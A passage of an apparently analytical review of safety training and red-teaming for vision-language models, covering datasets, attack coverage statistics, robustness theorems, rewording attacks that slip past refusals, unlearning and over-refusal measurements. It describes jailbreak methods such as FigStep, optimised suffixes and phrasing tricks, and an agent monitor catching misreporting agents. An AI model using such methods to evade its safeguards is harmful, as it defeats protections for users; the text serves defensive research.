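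Neither study examined pictures in this way. Pictures could be harder on reviewers than text, because a person can stop reading a disturbing passage but may take in a disturbing image at a glance. Blurring pictures or having a model screen them first would reduce the exposure, but somebody would still have to look at the cases that are difficult for the model.

### What models have taken over

Writing was the easiest task to automate. GPT-4V did the writing for VLGuard, and the dataset's size was limited by the price of using GPT-4V rather than the cost of human labour. Models now also do much of the labelling, although their safety training can make them refuse. In SPA-VL, GPT-4V sometimes refused to choose between two answers because the material was too harmful, so Zhang and colleagues had to use Google's Gemini for those cases.

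Gou and colleagues tested whether ECSO, their inference-time defence, could be used to generate the safe answers instead. They kept VLGuard's pictures and requests but replaced its answers with ones that LLaVA-1.5-7B generated using ECSO. They fine-tuned one copy of that model on each version of the dataset, adding the same ordinary examples to both to preserve usefulness. On illustrations with harmful keywords, the copy trained on ECSO's answers was safer than the one trained on VLGuard's. In most categories, though, it was less safe than the original model running ECSO.

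Gou and colleagues conclude that ECSO's data are comparable to or better than "human-verified data". But GPT-4V wrote the original answers, so the experiment compares the output of two models. It shows that a developer can produce safe answers without paying for a stronger commercial model, but not that ECSO can replace a red team, because the pictures and harmful requests already existed. In the calculation above, ECSO would save the ten minutes spent on the safe answer.

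Qu and colleagues automated far more of the process. They wanted examples of implicit risks, such as a picture of a bookshop paired with a text about heating. Earlier datasets of this kind relied on people to choose the pictures, and the two that Qu and colleagues list contain only about 100 and 1,800 examples. Their method has five steps:

1. Gemini 1.5 Flash examines 10,000 everyday photographs for hidden hazards, such as a height from which someone could fall.
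2. It suggests an activity that could trigger each hazard and writes a harmless-sounding text about it. This produced 39 kinds of scenario.
3. The system searches a much larger image collection for similar pictures and generates matching texts.
4. Another model, InternVL2.5-78B, checks that the picture and the text are each harmless and that the combination creates the expected risk.
5. A model writes an unsafe answer without being told about the picture, and a safe answer after being told about the risk.

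The resulting dataset has 35,610 pairs. People inspected a random sample of 500 and found that all met the requirements. If those checks were accurate, the error rate in the whole dataset is probably below about 0.6%. That is far lower than in VLGuard, where a researcher disagreed with GPT-4V about 19 of 100 pictures, but the low rate may partly reflect how strictly people applied the requirements.

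Qu and colleagues also tested nine models on judging safe and unsafe answers to 500 manually checked examples. Six recognised fewer than half of the unsafe answers, which is worse than guessing, and GPT-4o recognised 55.1%. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash and InternVL2.5-78B did well, at 91.7% and 93.4%, and both were used to build the dataset. They may be better judges, but the building process also tends to keep examples whose risks these models can recognise, because automatic review can't reveal risks that the reviewing model misses.

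The dataset also leaves out harms that need an openly unsafe picture or text, such as those involving gambling or drugs. Qu and colleagues evaluated it by training models to judge safety, so the results don't show how much safer it would make a model that answers users.

*ContraSafe-VL* (2026) automates the labels and the harmless look-alikes on a similar scale. Its 53,101 requests cover both original and edited pictures, and several models vote on whether each request is safe. Two reward models then score the candidate answers for harmlessness and helpfulness. The answer with the highest combined score becomes the preferred one, and a random alternative becomes the rejected one. Voting removes occasional mistakes but can't correct an error that most of the models share.

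Even this dataset depends partly on earlier human work. Models generated its additional requests after being shown example conversations from HH-RLHF, the public collection in which Anthropic released its crowdworkers' attacks. Developers can therefore spread the cost of human red-teaming over many later datasets, as long as the old attacks remain relevant.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) makes the boldest claim about saving time, which is that its red-teaming agent reduces weeks of work to hours. All three authors list Dreadnode as their affiliation, and the agent uses Dreadnode's software, so they may have a commercial interest in the claim. Operators normally choose attack methods, connect them to scoring tools and rebuild the setup when it fails. With the agent, they describe a goal in ordinary language, and the agent assembles the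 attack from a library of more than 45 methods. In a case study on Meta's Llama Scout, about 85% of attacks succeeded without any human-written code. This shows that the agent can find attacks, but it doesn't measure the time saved. The claim also doesn't cover writing a harm policy or preparing safe answers for training.

### What people still have to do

A developer still has to decide what the model should refuse. Other models can sort examples into categories, but the developer is responsible for the policy and has to settle the difficult cases. Bullwinkel and colleagues also leave it to people to decide which risks to test first and to define new kinds of harm, since existing test sets measure only harms already identified. OpenAI's researchers did similar work for GPT-Red when they chose its goals and the material it could alter.

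People also have to check answers that models can't judge reliably. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model could recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content well enough, but was less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Microsoft brought in specialists for some of these cases. Crowdworkers can't easily replace specialists. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether their crowdworkers knew enough about weapons or chemistry to tell whether a dangerous-looking answer was correct.

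Cultural knowledge is harder to automate than translation. Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English and found that refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. But what counts as harmful can differ between countries, and Bullwinkel and colleagues want people from different cultures to help define it.

The claim that red-teaming is labour-intensive therefore describes the methods of 2022 better than those of 2026. Developers no longer need people to write thousands of attacks and refusals, although they may still need people to select pictures. Most of the remaining work calls for judgement or specialist knowledge. It takes fewer hours, but each hour is likely to cost more than the $30 in the example.

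## How large the space of attacks is and how coverage can be measured

Even if models wrote every training pair for free, the pairs might not cover enough of the attacks that people will try. Whether they do depends partly on how many kinds of attack there are.

### Counting kinds of attack

Suppose a developer sorts attacks by nine types of harm (as many as VLGuard has), eight attack classes, ten languages and four kinds of input (text, images, audio and video). These invented but reasonable choices give a grid of

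9 × 8 × 10 × 4 = 2,880 cells

With ten training pairs per cell, the dataset needs 28,800 pairs. That is a lot of work if each pair takes an hour, but not if an automated pipeline produces them. SPA-VL has more than three times as many samples, although its 53 subcategories distinguish kinds of harm rather than kinds of attack.

The size of the grid depends on how finely the developer divides it. The harm taxonomies that Lin and colleagues survey range from five broad areas to 61 specific types, and 61 types would give 19,520 cells. Attackers can also combine classes, for example by putting harmful writing in a picture and a jailbreak suffix in the text. Counting each of the 28 possible pairs as its own class raises the number of classes from 8 to 36. With 61 harm types, the grid would then have 87,840 cells and need 878,400 training pairs. Combinations of three classes would add more.

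Most of these cells matter little, however. Some are impossible, such as an attack through a picture on text-only input, and attackers rarely use many of the others. Let w_k be the share of real attacks that fall in cell k, and r_k the probability that the trained model resists them. Then

coverage = Σ w_k · r_k

If 144 of the 2,880 cells contained 90% of all attacks, 1,440 pairs would be enough to put ten in each of them. If the training worked in those cells, coverage would be about 90%, even though the other 95% of the grid had no pairs. But developers can estimate w_k only from attacks they have noticed, and attackers move to other cells when the popular ones stop working.

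### Counting pictures

A grid treats all the pictures in a cell as one kind of input. Counting them individually gives a very different number. A colour picture of 336 by 336 pixels has three values per pixel, or

336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 values

If each value has 256 possible levels, the number of different pictures has more than 815,000 digits. Even if the attacker can make only tiny changes, moving each value by at most four levels in either direction, no dataset could list all the variants of a single photograph, because their number has more than 323,000 digits.

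Pi and colleagues are right that the space of images is larger than the space of texts, but both are far too large to enumerate. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 tokens, a number with 451 digits. Size alone therefore can't explain why images are harder to defend. A more important difference is that an attacker can change pixel values slightly but can't do the same with words, which makes images easier to optimise against a model's weights.

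### Covering kinds of attack instead of every input

A model may learn to refuse a kind of attack from a few examples, so training may not have to include every input. VLGuard supports this, since training on it stopped FigStep's attacks, which use pictures of written requests, even though the dataset contains no such pictures.

The reply assumes that a model responds the same way to attacks of the same kind, even when irrelevant details differ, and that developers know the kinds in advance.

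Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, provide evidence against the assumption that irrelevant details don't matter. They gave models harmless requests on sensitive topics, such as privacy or self-harm, and attached unrelated pictures. A blank white picture raised the refusal rate from 12% to 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 12% to 46% for GPT-4o mini, but had no significant effect for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

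They then kept a picture attached throughout and changed one property at a time, using the same 100 requests for both versions.

| Change to the attached picture | Model | Change in refusals (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| White to black | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +22 |
| Blank to unrelated content | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +30 |
| Blank to unrelated content | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28 |
| Blank to unrelated content | GPT-4o mini | +1 |
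| Blank, 256 × 256 to 1,536 × 1,536 pixels | Qwen3-VL-8B | +16 |

Longer input alone did not explain the effect of picture size. When the researchers padded the text of each request to the same number of tokens as the largest picture, Qwen3-VL-8B refused no more often than it did without padding.

Irrelevant pictures affect harmful requests too, making them succeed more often in some cases and less often in others. A blank picture cut the attack success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 18% to zero and raised it on Pixtral-12B from 48% to 81%. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the rate fell for three of the four ways the attacker encoded the request and rose by 10 points for the fourth, although that rise narrowly missed statistical significance.

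A developer who tests a cell of the grid with one white picture may therefore get a misleading result for the whole cell. Testing several pictures per cell would help, but it multiplies the number of tests. The problem also differs between models, since GPT-4o mini reacted strongly to the presence of a picture but hardly at all to its properties. The study compared only a few fixed pictures, none natural photographs, so it doesn't show how much refusals vary across the pictures people normally send.

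### Checking training data against a taxonomy

Developers who accept that they only need to cover kinds of attack, rather than every individual attack, can check which kinds their data contain. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *StepSafe* for a monitor that reads each action an AI agent proposes and decides whether to let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop it.

Their taxonomy classifies each violation by which of 12 safety rules the agent broke, which of 10 kinds of error it made, which of 10 kinds of harm could follow, and which of 8 sources the pressure to misbehave came from. Existing recordings of agents contained few examples of some categories, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 write 512 more violations, each paired with a harmless version that was identical up to the decisive step. They aimed 328 of these pairs at mistakes the monitor had made in training and 184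 at categories with too few examples.

With the new data, the share of violations in which an agent misreported something important grew 7.9 times, the share in which it lost track of the current situation grew 3.6 times, and the share prompted by its stored memory grew 2.7 times. Two categories, environmental harm and faulty governing rules, remained essentially uncovered. Gu and colleagues report that, on test sets containing none of the new examples, the red-team data helped the monitor stop more violations while interrupting less harmless work.

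This is a useful way to find gaps, and it shows that automated red-teaming can fill some of them. But the researchers counted each of the four descriptions separately. The categories form 9,600 combinations (12 × 10 × 10 × 8), and 512 new violations can cover at most about 5% of them. GPT-5.6 models also labelled the data, wrote the new violations and reviewed them, so the comparison could miss a kind of violation that those models don't recognise. Because the test concerns agents' actions, it doesn't measure how well similar data would protect a model against harmful pictures.

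### Estimating what the red team has missed

No taxonomy can count attacks that belong to none of its categories. Statistics offers a way to estimate how often they will turn up. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of types that have appeared exactly once:

P(next success is of a new type) ≈ N₁ / N

The chance that the next successful attack from the same source will be of a new type is about N₁/N, where N is the number of successful attacks so far and N₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. If a red team has 1,000 successful attacks and 120 of them are the only one of their type, about 12% of the next successes will be of a new type. This is because an attack picked at random from the 1,000 has a 12% chance of being the only one of its type, in which case it would have looked new to someone who had seen only the other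 999.

The estimate depends on what counts as a type. If the red team sorts the same 1,000 attacks into nine broad categories of harm, it will probably find no type with only one example, so the estimate will be zero. If it treats every different wording as a type, the estimate could be close to 100%. The estimate also applies only to the source that produced the attacks. Lin and colleagues point out that automated searches for attacks often lack diversity, so a low estimate may mean only that the search keeps finding the same kinds of attack. The estimate is most useful for deciding when a particular red team or attacking model has stopped producing new types.

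A developer may instead want to know how often the model still fails after training. If each test fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three:

p ≤ 3/n, with about 95% confidence

A model that passes all of 3,000 tests could still fail 0.1% of the time. Showing that it fails less than once in a million attempts would take about three million tests with no failures.

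Even a small failure rate matters when attackers can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. In practice, attempts are not fully independent, because a request that fails once may fail every time. An attacker can make repeated failure less likely by varying the request. Developers can limit the number of attempts by suspending accounts that repeatedly send harmful requests.

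### When the attacker chooses where to look

All these calculations assume that future attacks come from the same distribution as past ones, but an adaptive attacker can choose a different distribution. If an attacker looks for types of attack that the red team missed, nearly every success may be new, whatever the Good-Turing estimate was. An attacker who learns from each refusal also becomes more likely to succeed with each attempt, so the formula for repeated attempts underestimates the risk.

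The rule of three fails because it bounds only the average failure rate, while an attacker needs just one weak spot. Suppose the model always resists attacks in 2,879 cells of the original grid but fails half the time in the remaining one. Its average failure rate over the whole grid is 0.017%. If a developer spreads 3,000 random tests evenly over the cells, there is a 59% chance that none of them fails. The developer would then correctly conclude that the average failure rate is at most 0.1%, but an attacker who knew about the weak cell would succeed in about half of attempts.

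Testing every cell separately requires many tests. Ten tests without a failure in a cell are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% there. Showing that the rate is at most 0.1% in every cell would take 3,000 tests without a failure in each, or 8.64 million in total, and those tests would provide no information about attacks outside the grid.

The gap between average and worst case also appears in real results. After VLGuard training, LLaVA-1.5-7B resisted every FigStep attack, but an automated attacker that revised its prompts still succeeded 34% of the time. Developers can measure this kind of weakness better if their red team also adapts its attacks. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but the red team may fail to find one only because it didn't search well enough.

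### More data for robust learning

Some theorems suggest that covering attacks is difficult even in very simple settings. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a classifier that must separate two classes of points in d dimensions. Each class is normally distributed around its centre, and the two centres lie at opposite positions. The attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε.

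When the clouds are far enough apart, one labelled example is enough to classify unaltered points with an error of at most 1%. Resisting the attacker takes more data. No learning algorithm can do much better than guessing if the number of examples n satisfies

n ≤ c · ε²√d / log d

where c is a constant. For a fixed ε, the amount of data needed therefore grows roughly with √d, which is about 582 for a 336-by-336 colour picture. This doesn't mean that a developer needs 582 times as many training pairs, because the theorem leaves the constant open and ε² and the logarithm both reduce the total.

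The result also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second data model, in which every coordinate is either +1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each altered value back to +1 or −1 needs no more data to resist the attacker than to classify unaltered points. The extra difficulty appeared on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, where a network trained against attacks fitted all its training images but correctly classified only 47% of attacked test images, compared with about 87% of unaltered ones.

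These assumptions fit multimodal models poorly. Harmful and harmless requests don't form two symmetrical clusters, and a vision-language model has already learned a great deal before safety training starts. Weng and colleagues needed only 200 harmful pairs to stop nearly all attacks that optimised a separate picture for each request, although their test attacks resembled the training attacks. The theorem also covers only small changes to existing inputs, so it doesn't apply to pictures of written requests or to new pretexts.

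Later results complicate the conclusion about data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits a classifier's error under attack into how often it is wrong on unaltered inputs and how often an attack changes its prediction. Reducing the second part doesn't require labels, so much of the extra data can be unlabelled. If this carried over to multimodal models, developers could collect more pictures without paying anyone to write safe answers for them. But *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves for similar simple models that extra data can at first widen the gap between the test errors of adversarially trained and ordinary classifiers.

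### Trade-offs between kinds of robustness

More data may not help if resisting one attack makes a model vulnerable to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that this can happen. In their example, the correct label is +1 or −1, and a classifier can use one strong feature that usually equals the label and many weak features, each mostly noise but slightly correlated with the label.

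An attacker who may change every feature a little can reverse the lean of all the weak features without flipping the strong one. An attacker who may make a large change to a single feature can flip the strong one but hardly affects the weak ones together. A classifier can resist either attacker by relying on the other kind of feature, but it can't resist both. Writing R for the error rate under each attack, they show that every classifier f satisfies

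½ · [R_small changes(f) + R_large change(f)] ≥ ½

A classifier that always gave the same answer would do just as well.

The theorem requires that these features are the only evidence and that each attacker is just strong enough to reverse one kind. Harmful requests usually contain more evidence, because a disguised request must keep enough of its meaning for the model to give a useful answer. SafeMLLM reduced the average success rates of both an optimised-image attack and an optimised-text attack to 3% or less, so resisting one doesn't always mean being vulnerable to the other.

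The same paper's experiments are more relevant to the grid. Tramèr and Boneh trained image classifiers against several kinds of attack at once, which usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training against each kind alone. They then tested attacks that mixed weaker versions of two kinds. On handwritten digits, a model trained against both pixel noise and rotations and shifts was 83.8% accurate when the attacker could choose either kind for each image, but 62.6% accurate when the attacker could combine them. In the same comparison on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing two kinds of pixel noise on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Training against the attacks in two cells of the grid can therefore leave a model poorly protected against their combination, depending on the kinds of attack.

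They also found that a test can greatly overstate coverage. A digit classifier trained against three kinds of pixel noise appeared to resist all three when the attacks used gradients, because training had made the gradients uninformative. Against attacks that didn't need gradients, its accuracy was only about 50%.

### A limit on alignment by training

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, make the most direct theoretical case that training leaves some attacks open. They describe the text a language model produces as a mixture of a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

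P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part before the user writes anything, and safety training makes it small. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1. The theorem assumes that the average score of P₋ stays at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt. It also assumes that text from P₋ remains distinguishable from text from P₊, with each additional sentence providing more than β units of evidence on average (measured by KL divergence). Then some prompt with a length of

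(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences

brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero.

The proof works because the model uses the prompt as evidence about what kind of text should follow. Each sentence of bad behaviour in the prompt multiplies the odds of the bad part by roughly e^β, so a short prompt can overcome a very small α. Wolf and colleagues estimate that log 1/α is between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20 for the models and behaviours they studied. If log 1/α is 30, the bad part's starting weight is about one in ten trillion. With β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 3.4, so four sentences are enough. Halving α again would add less than a tenth of a sentence.

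Any model can be split mathematically into better and worse parts, so the theory is restricted by its assumptions about the worse part, P₋. A model might violate them if safety training removed a harmful ability altogether, or if the worse part started behaving well after certain prompts. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the two parts from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and used its sentences as prompts for the original. The original's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted, but they tested personality traits and political attitudes rather than help with crimes.

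The theorem covers only text. It applies to a multimodal model's text input if its assumptions hold, but extending it to pictures would require a similar account of how a picture shifts the odds between the two parts. The theorem proves that a harmful prompt exists, but coverage also depends on how likely attackers are to find and use that prompt, so the theorem does not show that safety training is useless.

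Wolf and colleagues conclude that their results make it important to control models at inference time. But they also extend the theorem to one such method, in which the model generates n answers and a scoring function picks the best-behaved one, and find that it lengthens the required prompt by only (log n)/β sentences. In the example above, choosing among 1,000 answers would add about 0.7 of a sentence.

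## Whether training on known attacks protects against new ones

Gaps in coverage matter less if a model that learns to refuse some attacks also refuses others. In the coverage formula, training on one cell of the grid would then also raise r_k, the probability of resisting an attack, in other cells. VLGuard gave some reason to expect this, because its protection extended to FigStep's pictures of written requests and to a category of harm absent from its training data.

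However, a model that refuses harmful requests may have learned to recognise harm, or only some incidental feature that the harmful requests in its training data share. Either model would score well on test requests written in the same style as the training data, but only the one that recognises harm will keep refusing when people phrase their requests differently.

### Refusals that depended on wording

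Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Mirage* that models trained on VLGuard relied heavily on how a question begins. More than 80% of VLGuard's harmless questions open in the same way, and another opening occurs only in harmful requests. Neither opening affects how dangerous a request is. Researchers call this link between an irrelevant feature and the correct response a spurious correlation.

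A rough calculation shows why a model would learn to rely on the common opening. VLGuard has about 1,000 harmless pairs and 2,000 harmful ones. Suppose 80% of the harmless questions and 5% of the harmful ones start with that opening (the 5% is invented). A model that used only the opening to decide would then answer 800 harmless questions and 100 harmful ones, and 89% of those answers would be correct decisions. Training favours any feature that predicts the target answer, and the opening is much easier to detect than harm.

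To test this, the researchers reworded harmful requests from VLGuard's test set so that they resembled its harmless questions. They made three versions of each request and counted the attack as successful if any version worked. They also reworded harmless requests, once each, to resemble the harmful ones. The table gives percentages for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last two rows give results for unlearning, the remedy Chen and colleagues propose.

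| Training | Attack success, original wording | Attack success, reworded | Harmless requests refused, original wording | Harmless requests refused, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.3 | 90.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| VLGuard, mixed | 0.2 | 55.0 | 4.5 | 91.8 |
| VLGuard, post-hoc | 0.2 | 46.8 | 2.7 | 90.8 |
| Unlearning with NPO | 2.5 | 12.9 | 2.5 | 11.7 |
| Unlearning with RMU | 1.3 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 7.6 |

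The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA was no more robust. After rewording, attacks succeeded 57.0% of the time with mixed training and 69.2% with post-hoc training.

Some of the increase comes from having three tries instead of one. With a single rewording, the success rate on the smaller model was about 25% for both kinds of VLGuard training. But extra tries don't explain the whole effect, because paraphrases without the tell-tale opening remained ineffective. Hiding that opening from the model sharply raised the probability of a refusal, while hiding the opening associated with harmful requests lowered it. Adding noise, blur or colour changes to the pictures changed the results by less than one percentage point, so the model was evidently responding to the text.

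The attack success rates may still be overestimates. A judge model decided which answers counted as unsafe, but its instructions were to check whether an answer was relevant, clear and detailed, and they never mentioned harm. A relevant warning could therefore count as a successful attack. Rewording may also have made some requests milder, which would help explain why the success rate rose even for the model without safety training. Neither problem affects the refusal rates for harmless requests. After one rewording, the VLGuard models refused more than 90% of these requests, while the original model still refused only 0.4%.

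Using more data and a different training method didn't remove the problem. Chen and colleagues tested a LLaVA model trained with reinforcement learning on 30,000 SPA-VL preferences. A single rewording raised attack success from about 12% to nearly 30%, and repeated tries raised it above 60%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from about 39% to 79%. The effective wording was different, however, because an opening that is rare in SPA-VL weakened the refusals, while a common one triggered them. An attacker would have to find what works on each model, but trying a few phrasings takes little effort.

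### Why more categories would not have helped

The training data covered the harms in these tests, because VLGuard's training and test requests fall into the same categories. Adding categories would not have solved the problem if the same model had written the new examples in the same style, because they would have contained the same correlation. In the grid, a reworded attack stays in its original cell. A developer could put a thousand pairs in that cell and still leave the model vulnerable if they were all phrased the same way.

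This also weakens the evidence from VLGuard's test on an unseen category. The model may have refused the privacy requests only because GPT-4V had phrased them like the harmful requests about other topics.

VLGuard pairs permitted and forbidden requests about the same picture, which prevents a model from learning to decide from the picture alone. But the model could still learn a shortcut from the text, because harmful and harmless requests tended to open differently. An obvious improvement would be to give both kinds of request the same range of openings. Chen and colleagues propose unlearning instead, so their results don't show how much this change would help.

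Even without rewording, VLGuard training made models refuse more harmless requests. The original LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 14.7% of SPA-VL's harmless questions, while the VLGuard-trained versions refused 60.4% and 68.7%. Zong and colleagues had found much less over-refusal on XSTest, where the model answered about 81% of the harmless prompts. One test of over-refusal is evidently not enough to show that a model has learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

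### The weaker result from an optimised attack

One finding in *Safety Mirage* is more favourable to VLGuard. The researchers also attacked the models with a piece of text optimised by computer to make a model comply. This attack succeeded only 5.5% of the time with mixed training and 4.1% with post-hoc training, about a tenth as often as rewording did. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the spurious correlations are the main weakness.

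However, their optimised attack was fairly weak. They optimised the text on LLaVA-1.5-7B, apparently before any safety training, using a single harmful request, and then added it to all the others. This raised the original model's attack success rate only from 64.3% to 72.9%. When Yin and colleagues let an attacker optimise text against the finished VLGuard models, attacks succeeded 52.5% of the time on average. VLGuard training therefore protects well against a ready-made attack of this kind, but much less well against one adapted to the trained model.

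### Unlearning as a remedy

Unlearning tries to remove a model's ability to produce certain material without teaching it a particular reply. Chen and colleagues expected this to avoid the shortcut, because the model never practises matching harmful requests with refusals. Their training minimises

ℓ_u(unsafe examples) + γ · ℓ_r(harmless examples)

The first term drives out the unsafe material, the second preserves ordinary ability, and γ sets the balance between them. The researchers tried two versions of ℓ_u. The first, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scrambles the model's internal vectors:

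ℓ_u = E‖M_θ(x) − c·v‖²

Here x is an unsafe request joined to a harmful answer, M_θ(x) is the model's internal representation of x at a few early layers, v is a random vector and c sets its size. As the loss falls, the representation of unsafe material moves towards a random point that carries no information later layers could use to build a harmful answer.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) works on probabilities:

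ℓ_u = E[ −(2/β) · log σ( −β · log( π_θ(x) / π_ref(x) ) ) ]

π_θ(x) is the probability that the current model gives for an unsafe example, and π_ref(x) is the original model's. With β = 0.6, the setting in the experiments, the loss is 2.31 at the start, when the two probabilities are equal. It falls to 0.75 when the current model's probability is a tenth of the original's and to 0.20 when it is a hundredth. The gains shrink as the probability falls, so training has less and less reason to keep changing the model.

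The loss term for harmless examples combines ordinary fine-tuning with a penalty for departing from the original model. For RMU, the penalty is the squared distance between the internal vectors of the original and fine-tuned models. When the researchers used standard unlearning objectives without ordinary fine-tuning, the models often became unstable or collapsed.

After rewording, both methods did much better than VLGuard fine-tuning. RMU held attack success to 10.2%, and to 22.1% with only a tenth of the safety data. The loss in ordinary ability was small. With RMU, accuracy on VQAv2, a test of questions about pictures, fell from 78.5% to 77.0%.

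But RMU rarely makes the model refuse. When harmful requests kept their original wording, the model refused 4.8% of them and answered 94.0% with irrelevant text. With NPO, it refused 51.1% and answered 46.4% with irrelevant text. Users who get an irrelevant answer don't receive dangerous information, but they also aren't told why or directed to help. That could be a serious failure if a user is at risk of self-harm.

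Irrelevant answers also make RMU's low over-refusal rate hard to interpret. The rate counts only harmless requests that the model refused. It would not rise if RMU answered a reworded harmless request with irrelevant text, even though that would help the user no more than a refusal. The question-answering scores suggest that such answers are uncommon for ordinary questions, but those scores don't cover the reworded requests.

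The argument for unlearning is also incomplete. The training has no refusals to copy, but it still treats unsafe and harmless examples differently, so a model could use the opening words to tell them apart, as it did with VLGuard. Chen and colleagues' results show that this happens much less with unlearning, but rewording still raises both attack success and refusals of harmless requests.

### Whether text training protects against attacks with images

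If safety training on text carried over to images, developers could use existing large text datasets and avoid most of the work of finding pictures. Zong and colleagues tested this by training LLaVA-1.5-7B on a text-only safety dataset. The table compares attack success rates, in per cent, after this training and after VLGuard training.

| Test | Original | Text-only data | VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
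| Harmful text requests | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same requests with a simple jailbreak suffix | 78.3 | 8.9 | 13.1 |
| Unsafe requests about safe images | 87.5 | 85.1 | 0.9 |
| Unsafe images | 72.6 | 56.6 | 0.2 |
| FigStep | 90.4 | 87.0 | 0.0 |

Training on the text data protected models slightly better than training on VLGuard against the suffix attack, but it hardly protected them against FigStep. Zong and colleagues conclude that vision-language models need safety data that includes images.

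Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, reached the opposite conclusion a few months later. They argue that every input to a vision-language model, whatever its form, passes through the language model before an answer comes out. If the language model has unlearned how to produce harmful text, it should make no difference whether the request came as words or as a picture. Their training uses text alone and minimises

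−0.5 · l(harmful answer) + l(refusal) + KL(original model ‖ new model, on harmless prompts)

where l is the usual loss, −Σ log P(next token). The minus sign in front of the first term makes the harmful answer less likely. The other terms teach a short refusal and keep the model's behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original.

They compared this with training on image attacks. Their two tests were JailbreakV and Jailbreak in Pieces, an attack that splits the harm between an image and text. The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B, as judged by Llama Guard.

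| Training | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailbreakV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 37.5 |
| Refusals of FigStep attacks | 61.1 | 38.2 |
| Unlearning on FigStep attacks | 28.5 | 21.0 |
| Refusals of JailbreakV attacks | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| Unlearning on text alone | 7.5 | 1.8 |

Training models to refuse FigStep attacks gave little protection against Jailbreak in Pieces and none against JailbreakV. Training on JailbreakV, which contains many kinds of attack, protected well against Jailbreak in Pieces too. The variety of attacks therefore mattered more than whether the training included pictures. Unlearning generalised better than refusal training when both used the same FigStep data, which agrees with the later findings in *Safety Mirage*.

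### How benchmarks produced the disagreement

*VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of this conflict to the tests. In many image-safety benchmarks, the text of the request already reveals the harm in the picture. For example, a picture of online gambling might come with a question that mentions a gambling site. A model can refuse such a request without looking at the picture, so text training is enough to pass these tests.

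To measure this leak, they asked a judge model whether each image-text pair was unsafe, and then whether the text alone was unsafe. Across four benchmarks, the judge rated fewer than 1% of pairs as unsafe together but safe as text alone. This is not conclusive, because a judge that made little use of the pictures would give the same result, but their training experiments also support the finding. After training on text refusals, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave safe answers to 96.4% of SafeBench and 99.6% of VLSafe, compared with 99.2% and 96.0% after training on VLGuard.

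SafeBench and FigStep come from the same team, which makes the contrast with Zong and colleagues' result informative. The version of SafeBench that Hu and colleagues tested repeats the picture's content in the text. Text training evidently works only when the harmful words appear as text as well as in the image.

Hu and colleagues then built VLSBench, a set of 2,241 image-text pairs without the leak. GPT-4o rewrote harmful requests so that the words alone sounded harmless, then removed any that still revealed the harm or had lost their meaning. The pictures came from existing collections or an image generator, and the researchers reviewed the final pairs by hand. In one example, the picture shows drugs and syringes, while the text mentions only getting fast results with "this equipment". The table shows the percentage of safe answers, meaning those that refuse or give a suitable warning.

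| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 6.6 | 8.7 | 13.8 |
| Refusals of text requests | 14.0 | 14.7 | 67.4 |
| Multimodal refusals (VLGuard) | 21.3 | 28.0 | 78.4 |

Multimodal training worked better than text training on all three models, but text training still helped. It produced about half the gain of multimodal training on the smaller LLaVA and about 83% on Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL is newer and may connect images to what it learned from text more effectively, but with only three models, the gap could also reflect other differences between them.

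The leak doesn't explain every result. Training on text-only data barely helped Zong and colleagues' model with unsafe requests about safe images, even though the harm in these requests is supposed to lie in the instruction. Some of the instructions depend on the picture. A request for a person's details, for example, sounds less alarming without a photograph of a stranger. The training mix may also have contributed. Zong and colleagues added 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples to the safety data, so most or all of the pictures in training came with helpful answers, while all the refusals came without pictures. The model could have learned to refuse only when there was no picture, which would be another spurious correlation.

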